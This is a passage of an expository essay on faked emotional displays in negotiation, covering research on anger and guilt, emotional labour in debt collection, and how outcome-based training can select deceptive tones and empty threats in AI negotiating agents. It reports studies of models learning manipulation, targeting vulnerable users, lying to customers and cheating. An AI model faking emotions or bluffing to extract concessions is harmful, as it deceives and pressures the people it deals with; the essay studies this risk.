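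Guilt and regret have the opposite effect. Negotiators who expressed them made a better impression but received smaller concessions, because the other side concluded that these negotiators had already claimed too much. Expressing happiness also leads to smaller concessions, as the Amsterdam sellers showed. An agent negotiating for a low price could therefore benefit from hiding some emotions as well as displaying others, and might do well just by never sounding pleased.

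The order of displays can also matter. Van Kleef and Côté report that negotiators gain more from anger when it follows happiness, because people then blame their own behaviour for the change instead of the other person's character. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes related experiments in which people felt they had lost control of the negotiation and conceded more when their counterparts seemed emotionally inconsistent.

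### How people spot faked anger

Many people already hide an emotion, or show a different one, to get a better result. The researchers Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho call this "emotion gaming." ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off* gives the example of a customer who exaggerates anger at a car dealer. It reports that in Andrade and Ho's experiments, emotional displays could help people get a better deal, but exaggerated ones could backfire.

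Emotional displays can backfire. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) distinguishes *surface acting*, showing an emotion one doesn't feel, from *deep acting*, working oneself into the feeling first. In a face-to-face experiment, people demanded more from a counterpart who surface-acted anger than from one who showed no emotion, because they trusted the angry one less.

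In a second experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants who were selling a car watched a video of a possible buyer. They asked for the highest price when the buyer surface-acted anger, a lower price when he showed no emotion, and the lowest when he deep-acted anger. The deep actor seemed tougher. Participants were less likely to call the surface actor authentic, so something in his performance must have shown that he didn't feel the anger.

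Neither performance had a real threat behind it. The deep actor may have felt real anger, but he had no car to buy and no plan to walk away. Viewers could tell whether the anger was felt, and they treated that as evidence of whether the threat was real. Frank's commitment theory relies on this connection between feeling and threat, and a good actor can exploit it.

Another set of four experiments, by Campagna and colleagues, tracked the effects of faked anger after the deal was made. In *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, they argue that earlier studies made faked anger look more effective than it is, because a program or a trained assistant had expressed it. In their own studies, faked anger brought little advantage during the negotiation and caused what they call "blowback", lasting damage when the two sides later had to carry out the deal or do business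 again.

How badly people react to a false emotional display depends on the emotions involved and on the observer. In *So You Want Me to Believe You're Happy or Angry?*, Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 500 participants who negotiated over pay rises. Participants reacted better to an angry opponent who pretended to be happy than to a happy one who pretended to be angry. In *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions*, Hideg and van Kleef (2017) found that people who are less comfortable with contradiction react worse to fake emotions.

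Across the three studies in *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience*, people who faked anger felt guilty and thought less of themselves afterwards. In *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom also found that negotiators who used anger felt guiltier and thought the other side trusted them less. Guilt presumably stops some people from using the tactic again, but a reward based on price includes nothing that would discourage an agent in the same way.

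Text lacks most of the signs that betray a human faker, such as facial movements and tone of voice. A language model can write "I'm fed up with this" in the same words as a person who means it. It can also add typing errors, as the Amsterdam researchers did to make their notes look human.

A reader can still check whether the words fit the behaviour. If a buyer says it is leaving and then raises its offer three times, its anger looks fake. But checking this takes time, and many sales are over after a few messages. The sellers in the third Amsterdam experiment could spot false messages because they could also read the buyer's private notes. The nearest equivalent to those notes in Liu and colleagues' agent is its written reasoning, which the seller never sees.

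An agent's faked anger might therefore avoid the penalty that the surface actor faced. But it might also do worse, because a seller who knows the buyer is a program could assume all of its emotions are fake and respond to its anger by raising the price.

### Anger from a known machine

In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) tested how people respond to emotional displays when they know they are negotiating with a computer. They gave 150 people recruited at a Californian business school the same phone-selling task and told them the buyer was a computer agent. The agent again followed a fixed series of offers. After the first, third and fifth rounds, it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in typed text or on an animated face.

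They excluded people who agreed early, as the Amsterdam researchers had, leaving 126 sellers. The table compares these sellers' average concessions with those in the first Amsterdam experiment. Both groups faced a script, but only the Californian sellers knew they were facing one.

| Buyer's display | Points conceded by sellers who believed the buyer was a student | Points conceded by sellers who knew the buyer was a program |
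|---|---|---|
| Anger | 210 | 151 |
| None | 173 | 100 |
| Happiness | 122 | 48 |
| Gap between anger and happiness | 88 | 102 |

The Californian sellers conceded less whichever emotion the buyer showed, but the difference between their concessions to anger and to happiness was no smaller. Text worked at least as well as facial expressions. Sellers conceded an average of 180 points to typed anger and 128 to an angry face, though that difference may be due to chance. They also rated how much anger the agent had "experienced", and gave the angry versions about 5 out of 7.

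The comparison is rough. The two groups came from different countries and took part years apart. The Amsterdam sellers also thought they were reading private notes, while the Californian agents addressed sellers directly. The agents' angry sentences were close copies of the open messages that had little effect in the third Amsterdam experiment, where sellers also had private notes to read.

A more serious limit is that only the difference between the angry and happy agents was statistically reliable. The angry agent did better than the neutral one on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. A company deciding whether to make its agent angry would want to compare anger with ordinary politeness, and this experiment provides only weak evidence on that comparison.

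De Melo and colleagues wrote that if an agent met each person only once, it would be tempting to advise designers to make it always angry, at least when the person isn't the more powerful side. They added that people often deal with the same counterpart again. In research by van Kleef that they cite, people kept conceding to someone who had been angry in an earlier negotiation, but they could not refuse the second negotiation.

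### Working backwards from a display to a goal

One explanation for why people give in to a program's anger is *reverse appraisal*. Psychologists who study appraisal hold that emotions come from judging events against one's goals. An observer can work backwards from someone's emotional reaction to infer what they want and what they think has happened.

Van Kleef and Côté summarise work by de Melo and colleagues on what people infer from a counterpart's emotional displays. People took happiness to mean that events were helping the counterpart's goals, and sadness to mean that something was blocking those goals. They took anger to mean that something was blocking the goals and that the counterpart blamed somebody else. They took regret to mean that the counterpart blamed itself.

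The laptop shows how this can affect a price. Suppose the seller thinks that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $430 or $480. Suppose also that 60% of buyers with the lower limit would get angry at a price of $460, but only 20% of those with the higher limit would. After an angry message, the chance that the limit is $430 rises from 50% to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

Suppose the buyer is an agent that writes angry messages regardless of its limit. Its anger contains no information about its limit, so the chance should stay at 50%. A seller who treats its anger like a person's will still arrive at 75%.

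This calculation works even if the buyer feels nothing, as long as the seller believes that the display depends on what the buyer wants. That belief is reasonable for many programs, since a designer may well have linked the angry face to a bad offer. It would explain why sellers responded even when they knew the buyer was a computer.

Reverse appraisal can also help both sides. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people watched an AI's emotional reactions before a game, worked out what it wanted and reached agreements that were better for both. This depends on the reactions being honest and easy to read. In another study the paper mentions, people found it harder to infer the preferences of an android that displayed intense joy than those of a character on a screen.

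In Keskin and colleagues' own experiment, 66 people bargained with a humanoid robot that read their faces and adjusted its offers. The robot earned more and drew larger concessions when it kept adapting to each person's expressions than when it used a fixed model of faces. The experiment didn't test emotional displays by the robot, but a robot that can read faces could also watch how a person reacts to its displays.

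### Whether people care what happens to a program

People can draw inferences from a counterpart's anger without feeling sympathy, but displays of sadness and disappointment need sympathy to work. Whether they work for a machine therefore depends on whether people care how it fares. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a relevant experiment in Osaka, in which 78 people divided 100 points with a counterpart over ten rounds. A third of them played against other people and the rest against GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. They exchanged only offers, with no emotional displays, so the experiment isolates the effect of knowing whether the counterpart is a person or a machine.

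One player proposed how to split the points, and the other could accept or reject the proposal and make a counteroffer. Each rejection reduced the points' value. After the first, the second player's points were worth only 40% of their original value. If the players had not agreed after three proposals, both got nothing.

People who made the first offer gave humans 41.7 points on average and the AI 38.2. They proposed an equal split to humans in 27 of 130 games, and to the AI in only 9. The model's points were worth nothing to anyone in this version, so it is perhaps surprising that people gave it so much. (They had a selfish reason to, since the model could reject a low offer.)

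People were about as willing to refuse the AI as a person, accepting 86% of the AI's offers below half and 85% of such offers from humans. The AI nearly always offered 40 points, and people could not gain by rejecting that. Even if the AI had then offered all 100 points, they would have been worth only 40 to the person who refused. People still turned down 18 of its 130 opening offers. Some may have misjudged the game, but the refusals look like attempts to punish the program, even though refusing could leave people with fewer points.

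In a third version, points that went to the AI could end up with a person, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid from an AI agent's earnings in someone else's game. Acceptance of offers below half rose to 98%, but first offers to the AI hardly changed, at 38.3 points. The experimenters did not state explicitly that another person might benefit, so participants had to infer it from the payment rules.

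This last version is the closest to commerce, where an agent usually bargains on someone's behalf. It suggests that people may make allowances for the person behind a program that they wouldn't make for the program itself. If so, an agent that writes "I'm heartbroken" would have less effect than one that writes "the student I'm buying this for will be heartbroken", though the Osaka experiment tested neither sentence.

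Other evidence points to a loss of goodwill. Fu and colleagues cite a study of imagined job negotiations in which people expected to trust an AI counterpart less than a human one and to be less satisfied afterward. Giving the AI an avatar didn't remove the difference.

Knowing that the counterpart is a machine seems to weaken some emotional displays more than others. The best evidence on anger is a single experiment from 2011, in which anger kept its full advantage over happiness. People can draw conclusions from a program's anger without liking the program or believing that it suffers. Appeals to pity or guilt probably lose more, because they work only if the other person cares, and people in Osaka were less generous to a machine when no human stood to gain.

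## Display rules: how employers already choose emotions for results

Companies were choosing which emotions their workers should display to get results long before they had AI agents. Airlines taught their staff to be warm, and collection agencies taught theirs to be alarming. Research on these jobs describes much of the emotional display a company might want from an agent, and the difficulty people have producing it.

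### Showing more, less, nothing or something else

The psychologist Paul Ekman coined the term *display rules* in the late 1960s for the norms people learn as they grow up about who can show which emotion, to whom and when. As he recalls in *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, he wanted to reconcile his research, which suggested that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions, with the view of anthropologists such as Margaret Mead that expressions depend on culture. Two peoples could have the same grieving face, for example, but one might expect mourners to hide it.

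*Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) lists four ways people can change how they show an emotion to follow a display rule. A buyer who is slightly annoyed to hear that a laptop costs $460 can *intensify* the annoyance into fury, *de-intensify* it into a faint sigh, *neutralise* it with a blank face, or *mask* it with a smile.

Ekman (1993) describes display rules as rules that a culture prescribes. The 1969 paper also links them to a person's role, age, sex and status, and even to a single family's habits. An employer's display rules apply to a role, so a worker can stop following them when a shift ends.

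Ekman and Friesen's paper was mainly about lying, and they argued that people control some parts of the body better than others. Everyone gets practice in managing their face because other people watch it and comment on it, but hardly anyone comments on feet. People should therefore lie best with their faces and give the most away with their legs and feet. Ekman and Friesen called it *leakage* when a movement reveals a feeling that someone is trying to hide. The face leaks too, in expressions so brief that most observers miss them. They illustrated the idea with psychiatric interviews, so it was closer to a hypothesis than a result.

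### Smiling for a wage

In *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild (1983) defined *emotional labour* as managing one's feelings for a wage, to create a face and manner that others can see. She estimated that about a third of American workers, and half of working women, had jobs that demanded a lot of it.

Her main example was Delta Airlines, where she sat in on flight attendant training. A pilot told the trainees that their smile was their biggest asset and that they should "really lay it on". Airlines used a guidebook's service rankings when they set standards for their staff. The guidebook's inspectors sometimes made themselves difficult on purpose to see whether attendants would lose their tempers. Delta ranked first out of fourteen airlines in 1980.

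An attendant could produce the smile by surface acting, or by deep acting, which meant making herself feel warm first. Hochschild took the second idea from the Russian theatre director Constantin Stanislavski, whose friends once pretended to operate on him at a party. They blindfolded him, spoke with great concern and rattled basins. He began to wonder whether they might really cut him open, and he trembled without acting.

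Delta asked its flight attendants to imagine the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests. This became difficult when airlines sped up the work and an attendant faced 300 demanding strangers. Many attendants fell back on surface acting and then worried that they were "phony". Some stopped acting altogether, which they called going "into robot", and this annoyed passengers.

Employers can also use rewards and penalties to enforce a smile. In 1982 the Winn-Dixie supermarket chain pinned dollar bills to the uniforms of cashiers in six Florida stores. A customer who didn't get a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you could claim the dollar. A cashier with a perfect record after two weeks earned a dollar, and one who lost too many dollars could expect a lecture from the boss.

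### Alarm by telephone

Hochschild also visited a collection agency, where a sign in the back room read "Create alarm". Training took about an hour. A new collector received a short briefing, four albums of recorded model calls and a pile of accounts. The boss asked one novice whether he couldn't get madder. When a debtor complained about a collector's rudeness, the boss laughed and patted the collector on the back.

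Collectors did a kind of deep acting too. They learned to picture debtors as loafers and cheats, which made it easier not to feel sorry for them. California law forbade swearing at debtors, and some collectors complained bitterly about it, but they found other ways to be insulting.

Robert Sutton studied a more systematic firm in *Maintaining Norms about Expressed Emotions* (1991). The firm selected, trained and rewarded bill collectors for conveying urgency, which he describes as high arousal with a hint of irritation. It then taught them to adjust the emotion they showed to the debtor's manner. They were supposed to show more irritation to friendly or indifferent debtors, who didn't seem worried enough to pay. They were supposed to be calm with angry debtors, so that the debtors would stop arguing and think about the bill, and warm with extremely anxious debtors, who were already worried.

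This often went against what the collectors felt. It is hard to be calm with someone who is shouting, or harsh with someone who is pleasant. The firm taught them to stay detached, and to vent only where the debtor couldn't hear.

Sorting debtors was nothing new. Bass, a former bill collector who wrote a thesis on the trade, describes how collectors and creditors sort debtors into types to organise the pressure they apply. There is also some evidence that it works. In 192 recorded calls, credit collectors were best at getting debtors to discuss terms when they threatened people who were unresponsive and showed no negative emotion, and encouraged people who did show some. (The collectors chose whom to threaten, so other differences between the calls may explain part of this.)

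Sutton's collectors were following a policy, as an AI agent does. Their policy based the display on the debtor's mood, so the display didn't have to predict what the agency would do. Suppose an agency sues everyone who owes more than $1,000 after 90 days. A cheerful debtor with a $300 bill gets an irritated call, while a frightened one with a $3,000 bill gets a kind one. Only the frightened debtor is likely to be sued, so both would be misled if they took the collector's tone as a sign of what the agency will do.

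The person negotiating with a debt collector may also be putting on emotions. Debt settlement firms negotiate with collectors on behalf of people in debt. Tufail (2015) reports that employers in these firms praised women for being able to shift among sympathy, neutrality, anger and flirtatiousness as they pressed collectors for better terms.

### Harsh, then kind

Changing the display can itself be a tactic. Rafaeli and Sutton (1991), in *Emotional Contrast Strategies as Means of Social Influence*, studied criminal interrogators and bill collectors who use the good cop, bad cop routine, and identified five versions of it. In each version, the harshness makes the kindness seem greater. Two people can take turns being harsh and kind, or play the two parts at the same time. One person can alternate between them. A kind interrogator can warn of a harsh colleague who never appears, or can be kinder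 than the suspect expected.

One of Hochschild's collectors made the threat seem to come from someone else. He offered to let people pay in small amounts and warned that otherwise "they" would send a letter in a week.

Relief may be part of the explanation. Dolinski (2011) reviews research on "fear-then-relief", in which people become more compliant when the cause of their fear suddenly disappears. In a well-known field experiment, jaywalkers heard what sounded like a police whistle, turned round and saw no police officer. They were then more willing to do a stranger a favour. Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017), in *Mindlessly Polite*, describe a wider effect called the "emotional seesaw", where one emotion abruptly gives way to a contrasting one. A common explanation is that people briefly act without thinking after such a change. If so, the tactic clearly bypasses people's reasoning, even when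 everything they are told is true.

A company needs two employees, or one versatile employee, to do this well. A single program could write first as a stern account manager and then as a sympathetic colleague, and the debtor couldn't tell from a voice or face that they were the same.

### Whether the displays pay

Employers evidently believe that these displays bring in money. The research on smiles gives them only partial support.

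The most encouraging result comes from Tidd and Lockard's *Monetary Significance of the Affiliative Smile* (1978), in which they had a cocktail waitress give 48 customers a broad smile and another 48 a small one. The broad smiles earned $23.20 in tips, and the small ones earned $9.40. The difference is large, but it comes from one waitress.

Sutton and Rafaeli expected something similar in shops. But *Untangling the Relationship between Displayed Emotions and Organizational Sales* (1988), their study of 576 convenience stores, found that stores with friendlier clerks sold less. After studying stores more closely, they concluded that this was probably because of how busy the stores were, not because friendliness drove customers away. Busy stores sell more, but when there is a queue, clerks have less time for pleasantries and customers mainly want to leave quickly.

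How genuine a smile looks also seems to matter. In *Is "Service with a Smile" Enough?* (2005), Grandey, Fisk and colleagues showed people videos of a hotel check-in, varying how genuine the clerk seemed and how well the clerk did the job. Viewers found the genuine-seeming clerk friendlier, but seeming genuine made them more satisfied only if the clerk was also competent. In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues had 223 consumers deal with actors playing service staff. The authenticity of the display affected the customers' feelings, but the amount of smiling did not.

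These last two studies measured impressions and moods, so they don't show how much a genuine smile affects sales. But they suggest that a company gains little by ordering employees to smile more if the smiles look forced. People also react badly to anger that looks faked, as the car-selling experiment with surface-acted anger found.

An employer who wants convincing displays therefore wants deep acting, which is also easier on the staff. Hülsheger and Schewe pooled 95 studies in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (2011). Surface acting and having to show emotions one doesn't feel both correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with signs of poor well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Deep acting was only weakly linked to poor well-being and went with higher customer satisfaction. These correlations don't establish the cause, since exhausted workers may also have to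 fake more.

Not every worker can do deep acting, though. For *Helping Without Caring*, Polletta and Tufail observed and interviewed debt settlement workers. Male agents could claim to be educating their clients instead of selling to them. Polletta and Tufail suggest that workers need a respected role like this before they can feel what the job requires them to show.

### What holds people back

Grandey's *Emotional regulation in the workplace* sets out to explain how emotional labour can strain the worker and still be useful to the organisation. One flight attendant told Hochschild that after a long trip she was exhausted but couldn't stop giggling and chattering. This strain eventually hurts the employer too, because tired staff perform badly or leave. An AI agent can write its ten-thousandth apology as warmly as its first, so whatever happens inside the model, its operator doesn't have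 this problem.

Jang points out that experiments with programmed anger leave out what the angry negotiator goes through. That gap matters less for predicting what an AI agent will do, because the agent is also a program.

Leakage also limits people more than machines. An agent that writes has no body language, and a synthetic voice contains only the hesitation the software adds. Anthropic's "desperate" model could cheat and still sound composed, whereas a desperate person would be more likely to show their desperation.

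Conscience also influenced some of Hochschild's collectors. One went easy on people who admitted they had no money, and might let someone pay off $500 in instalments of $20. Another, who was collecting for a nappy service that charged customers for nappies they said they had never received, privately sided with the customers but didn't dare tell his boss. Collectors could make exceptions like these because nobody supervised every word.

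A model may also refuse some instructions, because developers train models to turn down certain requests. But it would tend to refuse in every similar conversation, so the operator would notice quickly and could reword the prompt or switch models. And an instruction such as "convey urgency" sounds harmless enough that a model may have no reason to refuse it.

The collection agency that Hochschild studied lost experience when people who disliked the work quit, and the collectors who stayed were the ones most comfortable with aggression. AI agents can't quit, so their operators don't face turnover that would make them consider what the job is like.

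The biggest difference with AI agents is probably how much control the operator has. Lindebaum argues in *I Rebel—Therefore We Exist* that organisations increasingly impose standard emotional displays on their workers. Winn-Dixie had to recruit customers as inspectors to get such displays from cashiers at a few stores. An agent's operator can add one sentence to the system prompt, and the rule applies to every customer's next conversation. The operator can then read all the transcripts, compare the takings and change the sentence the following day. AI systems now phone people about debts, so a firm could apply a rule like Sutton's to far more types of debtor than a human collector could remember.

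Uniformity makes misconduct harder for a company to hide. Human collectors each improvise, so a single cruel call is weak evidence about the firm. But if a thousand people receive the same message expressing hurt at the same point in a negotiation, they can find the pattern just by comparing their messages.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The comparison so far assumes that somebody chooses the display. Somebody put up the sign in the collection agency, and a court or a journalist could ask that person why. But if a company rewards an agent in training for the money it recovers, the agent may learn to alarm debtors without any sign or instruction.

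Workplaces are more like this than they seem. Employers often leave their display rules unwritten, and workers pick them up from what colleagues do and what the boss praises. The collectors in the agency Hochschild studied learned mostly this way, and high turnover helped determine which collectors stayed. She also suggests that commission may be especially good at promoting emotional labour, because it gives salespeople their own reason to work on what they show and feel.

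When customers didn't settle their bills, Delta used eight or nine outside agencies and paid them by results. About 40% of these customers paid once an agency had contacted them, and the agency got a third of the money. Delta didn't need to tell anyone to be frightening, since an agency that recovered more earned more. The airline still knew what kind of work it was paying for. The head of its billing department said he preferred the agency to be "the bad guy and Delta the nice guy".

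Somebody can usually describe even the unwritten rules at work. The collectors told Hochschild how they caught people off guard and when they got tough. But a trained agent may be unable to reliably describe its own tactics, and its developer may never have looked for them.

Training on results could also lead an agent to show less emotion than a manager would demand. A manager who believes in smiling can keep demanding smiles for years whether or not they help. An agent trained on sales in a busy convenience store would have no reason to stay friendly if that only slowed the queue, and might become quick instead. In debt collection, where fear may well bring in money, the same training could make an agent frightening even if nobody at the company wanted that.

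## How training for results can select an emotional display

An agent can pick up a tactic that nobody described to it because a language model's replies vary, and training for results selects among them. The model builds a message piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations. If it drafts a hundred replies to a seller who wants $460 for a laptop, most may be polite, a few irritated and one or two hurt.

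### From a stray phrase to a habit

Reinforcement learning favours whatever scored well in the agent's practice attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, points out that the model generates these attempts itself, so it can stumble on a strategy that was not in any example it was given. If that strategy scores better, the update makes the model more likely to use it again.

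Suppose the agent makes four attempts at buying the laptop. Two polite attempts each save $30 off the $460 price. An angry one drives the seller away and saves nothing. In the fourth, the agent starts out friendly, then acts disappointed, and saves $36. The average saving is $24. A common training method compares each attempt with that average, so the disappointed attempt gets +12, the polite ones +6 each and the angry one −24. The update makes everything the agent wrote in the disappointed attempt a little more likely, from the greeting to the line about feeling let down. Four attempts are too few to show much about which wording works, but over thousands of them, wording that tends to come before good prices becomes more common.

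### Three ways to ask for a discount

This example uses invented figures to show what happens when three tones differ in how often they close a deal and how much they save.

| Tone | Deals closed | Saving per closed deal | Average saving over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | $30 | $24 |
| Anger | 50% | $40 | $20 |
| Warmth, then disappointment | 75% | $36 | $27 |

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out an idealised update that fits this case. It starts with equal shares for all the options and repeatedly applies one rule, here with a step size of 1/3:

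new share = old share × exp(average saving / 3) ÷ total

Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%. Researchers in online learning call this rule "multiplicative weights", as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes.

| Rounds of training | Neutral | Anger | Warmth, then disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 7% | 68% |
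| 2 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 99.3% |

An advantage of $3 per negotiation is enough to make one tone almost universal in five rounds. A smaller step size would slow this down, but the same tone would still become the most common. Real training is messier because it estimates the savings from a limited number of attempts and changes a whole network instead of three shares.

The winner does depend on what the developer scores. If the score averages savings over closed deals only, anger wins at $40, and its share reaches 77% after one round. If the score is the number of deals, the neutral tone wins. A developer could therefore end up with an angry agent through a careless choice about how to count failed negotiations. (*EvoEmo* also favours candidates exponentially by reward, and its reward counts savings, speed and whether a deal closed.)

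### Why an empty threat can score better

These scores, like Liu and colleagues' reward, don't measure whether a display was sincere, so sincerity affects training only if it changes the result. Sincere threats often score worse than bluffs, so training can favor bluffing.

Suppose the agent threatens to leave unless the price drops to $420, and half of sellers agree. The rest hold out for $460, which is still $20 below the agent's limit of $480. An agent that carries out its threat gains $60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $30. An agent that stays and pays the $460 averages $40. Training with a reward based on price would thus teach the agent to make the threat but not carry it out. In Frank's theory, anger is useful because it makes people carry out threats even at a loss, which is the behavior this training would remove.

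Keeping its word would pay only if sellers could tell the two agents apart.

### What selection needs

Training can reward an emotional display only if the starting model sometimes produces it. Learning from human text more or less guarantees this for common emotions, because people often complain, plead and sulk in writing. Anthropic says that developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. It may therefore show emotions even if nobody trained it to. Assistants routinely express enthusiasm, concern and frustration.

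A behavior being possible isn't always enough for training to select it, though. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. In the hardest version, a model should switch to a hammer after the key fails twice, and the researchers controlled how often the games showed this switch. They then had the models attempt each puzzle several times and rewarded them for winning.

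A training run's chance of learning to switch depended on how many groups were expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won. The chance was one in ten with 10 such groups expected over the whole run, one in two with about 35, and nine in ten with 80. When the switch was too rare, training made it rarer, because the models kept earning rewards with the key.

An unusual emotional display could disappear in the same way. Suppose an agent turns from warm to disappointed in one practice negotiation in 1,000, and closes a deal in three-quarters of those. About 6 in every 1,000 groups of eight attempts would include a deal closed this way, so reaching the threshold of 35 such groups would take around 5,800 groups. The threshold may be different for a large model negotiating over laptops. But more practice can make up for rarity. In the puzzle world, with four or eight times as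 much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

In runs where the model learned the switch, it usually applied the switch to all nine kinds of obstacle, including one where it had never tried it during training. Similarly, an agent that learns to act disappointed about laptops might also act disappointed about sofas.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether outcome rewards can teach a model anything new or mostly make it do more of what it already does. The disagreement hardly matters for anger and disappointment, because the model can write both before training on outcomes starts. Safety training may make harmful displays rarer, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that random variation was enough for a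 safety-trained model to learn manipulative tactics against simulated users.

Some counterparts, though not all, also have to react to the display. If sellers give the same price whatever the agent's tone, every tone scores the same and training can favor one only by chance. But an agent can learn to use a display only on people who seem likely to give in. Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out vulnerable users even when they made up 2% of all users.

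The training procedure must also connect the reward to the display. This is hard because each negotiation produces only one number, which also depends on the seller, the opening offer and chance. With the invented figures above, a developer would need about 170 negotiations in each of the two better tones before the $3 gap was twice its standard error. A useless display can also become more common by accident. If angry messages happen to contain lower offers, and it is the lower offers that raise the reward, training will make the anger more common too.

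Developers can make it easier for a model to learn which emotional displays get results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried training a model on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, while also training it to predict the customers' comments on the pitches. Unlike a price, a comment can show which sentence persuaded the customer.

Training is less able to select an emotional display when rewards are rare. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose company profits by denying people what it owes them. Training on the company's preferred outcome didn't clearly increase lying, but the original model had reached that outcome in only 10% of practice conversations, so it had few successes to learn from.

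Finally, training will favour a display only if it works better than the alternatives or makes one of them work better. Suppose a neutral message with a very low opening offer closes 78% of deals and saves $38 on each. It would save almost $30 per negotiation on average, compared with $27 for the disappointed message, so the disappointed tone would become less common. But if adding a sad remark to the low offer worked even better, training would favour the combination.

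### What works against it

Failed deals are the most direct check on harsh displays. An angry agent that saves $40 per deal must close more than 60% of its deals to score higher than a neutral one, and more than 67.5% to score higher than a disappointed one. Failed deals are a weaker check on gentler displays. If the developer subtracts a penalty for each failed negotiation, the disappointed agent still scores higher than the neutral one until the penalty reaches $60, because it loses only five more deals per hundred.

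Repeat business could matter more. Suppose each seller would otherwise deal with the agent once more, saving it another $24 on average. If a disappointed tone put off more than one in eight of them, the lost savings would outweigh its $3 advantage. Training would account for this loss only if the score included those later deals, and Liu and colleagues' price-based reward stops at the end of a single negotiation.

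Training could include a counterpart that remembers earlier interactions. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, simulated customers carried their trust in the agent from one case to the next and lost the most trust when they caught a false claim. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, customers who started with low trust caught 72% of the lies, and those who started with high trust caught 32%. The researchers designed how these customers gained and lost trust, so the figures don't show how quickly a person would become suspicious. Also, a customer can check a false claim about a refund policy against the policy, but has no similar record for checking whether an agent is disappointed.

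Counterparts may also learn to give a display less weight once too many agents fake it, as in the earlier calculation of how much anger a seller should believe. If sellers responded less to disappointment, so that it saved less than $32 per closed deal, the neutral tone would be the better choice again. The agent's behaviour would change only if its developer retrained it on recent negotiations. Retraining against a simulated seller with fixed weights and no memory would not have this effect, because that seller can't learn to discount the display.

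Developers often restrain training directly by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without such a penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is instead a compromise:

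final share = original share × exp(average reward / β) ÷ total

This resembles the update rule above, but it describes the end result of training rather than a single step. Suppose the original model is neutral 98% of the time, angry 1% and disappointed 1%. Training raises disappointment to about 2.7% with β at 3, and to about 80% with β at 0.5. A strong penalty can therefore keep a rare display rare, but it also reduces savings, which gives a company a reason to weaken the penalty.

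The penalty also measures only distance from the original model, so it does little to discourage a manipulative display that the original model already used often. It is unclear whether an explicit penalty achieves much that stopping training early wouldn't. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which, for the same amount of drift, penalised models scored higher than unpenalised ones on the measure used in training but no higher on the real goal.

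### Practising on simulated people

Thousands of practice negotiations with people would be slow and expensive, so developers usually have another language model play the counterpart. The agent then learns what works on that model, which may not work on people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same airline and retail customers in 165 tasks with the same customer service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

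The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. They volunteered information that people left out, and when something went wrong, they tended to politely try another approach, while people complained or blamed the agent. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one model how people behave, it acted more like them in some ways, but its overall realism score fell.

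These customers weren't haggling, and the people were acting out a script. Still, an agent trying out anger can't learn much about how people react from a counterpart that stays polite whatever happens. Suppose a simulated seller puts up with anger and closes 90% of deals. Anger then saves $36 on average, much more than staying neutral. If human sellers close only 50%, the same agent saves $20 on average with them, less than if it had stayed neutral. Its anger costs the company money and subjects the sellers to shouting for no benefit. The opposite error is also possible. If a simulated seller never feels guilty, the agent can't learn to use guilt, even if guilt works on people.

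Some of what agents learn in simulation carries over to real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original model and one from a model trained on the choices of simulated customers. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, a gain close to the one in simulation. But they spent no money and only chose between single texts, whereas a person in a negotiation can get angry and end it.

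The gap may also protect people only for a while. A company can train its agent cheaply in simulation and then run A/B tests on real customers. Those tests would eliminate the displays that people ignore or resent and keep the ones that work on them.

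## Experiments in which agents are given emotions to display

Researchers have tried two ways of making an agent display emotions without relying on training to produce them. One is to write an emotion into the agent's instructions, such as "you feel angry". The other is to offer a menu of emotions and let a search program find which ones earn the most. In all the experiments below, the counterpart was another language model. The agent's emotion was always an explicit setting, so the experiments can't show whether an agent without such a setting would start displaying emotions.

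### Six moods for buyers and six for sellers

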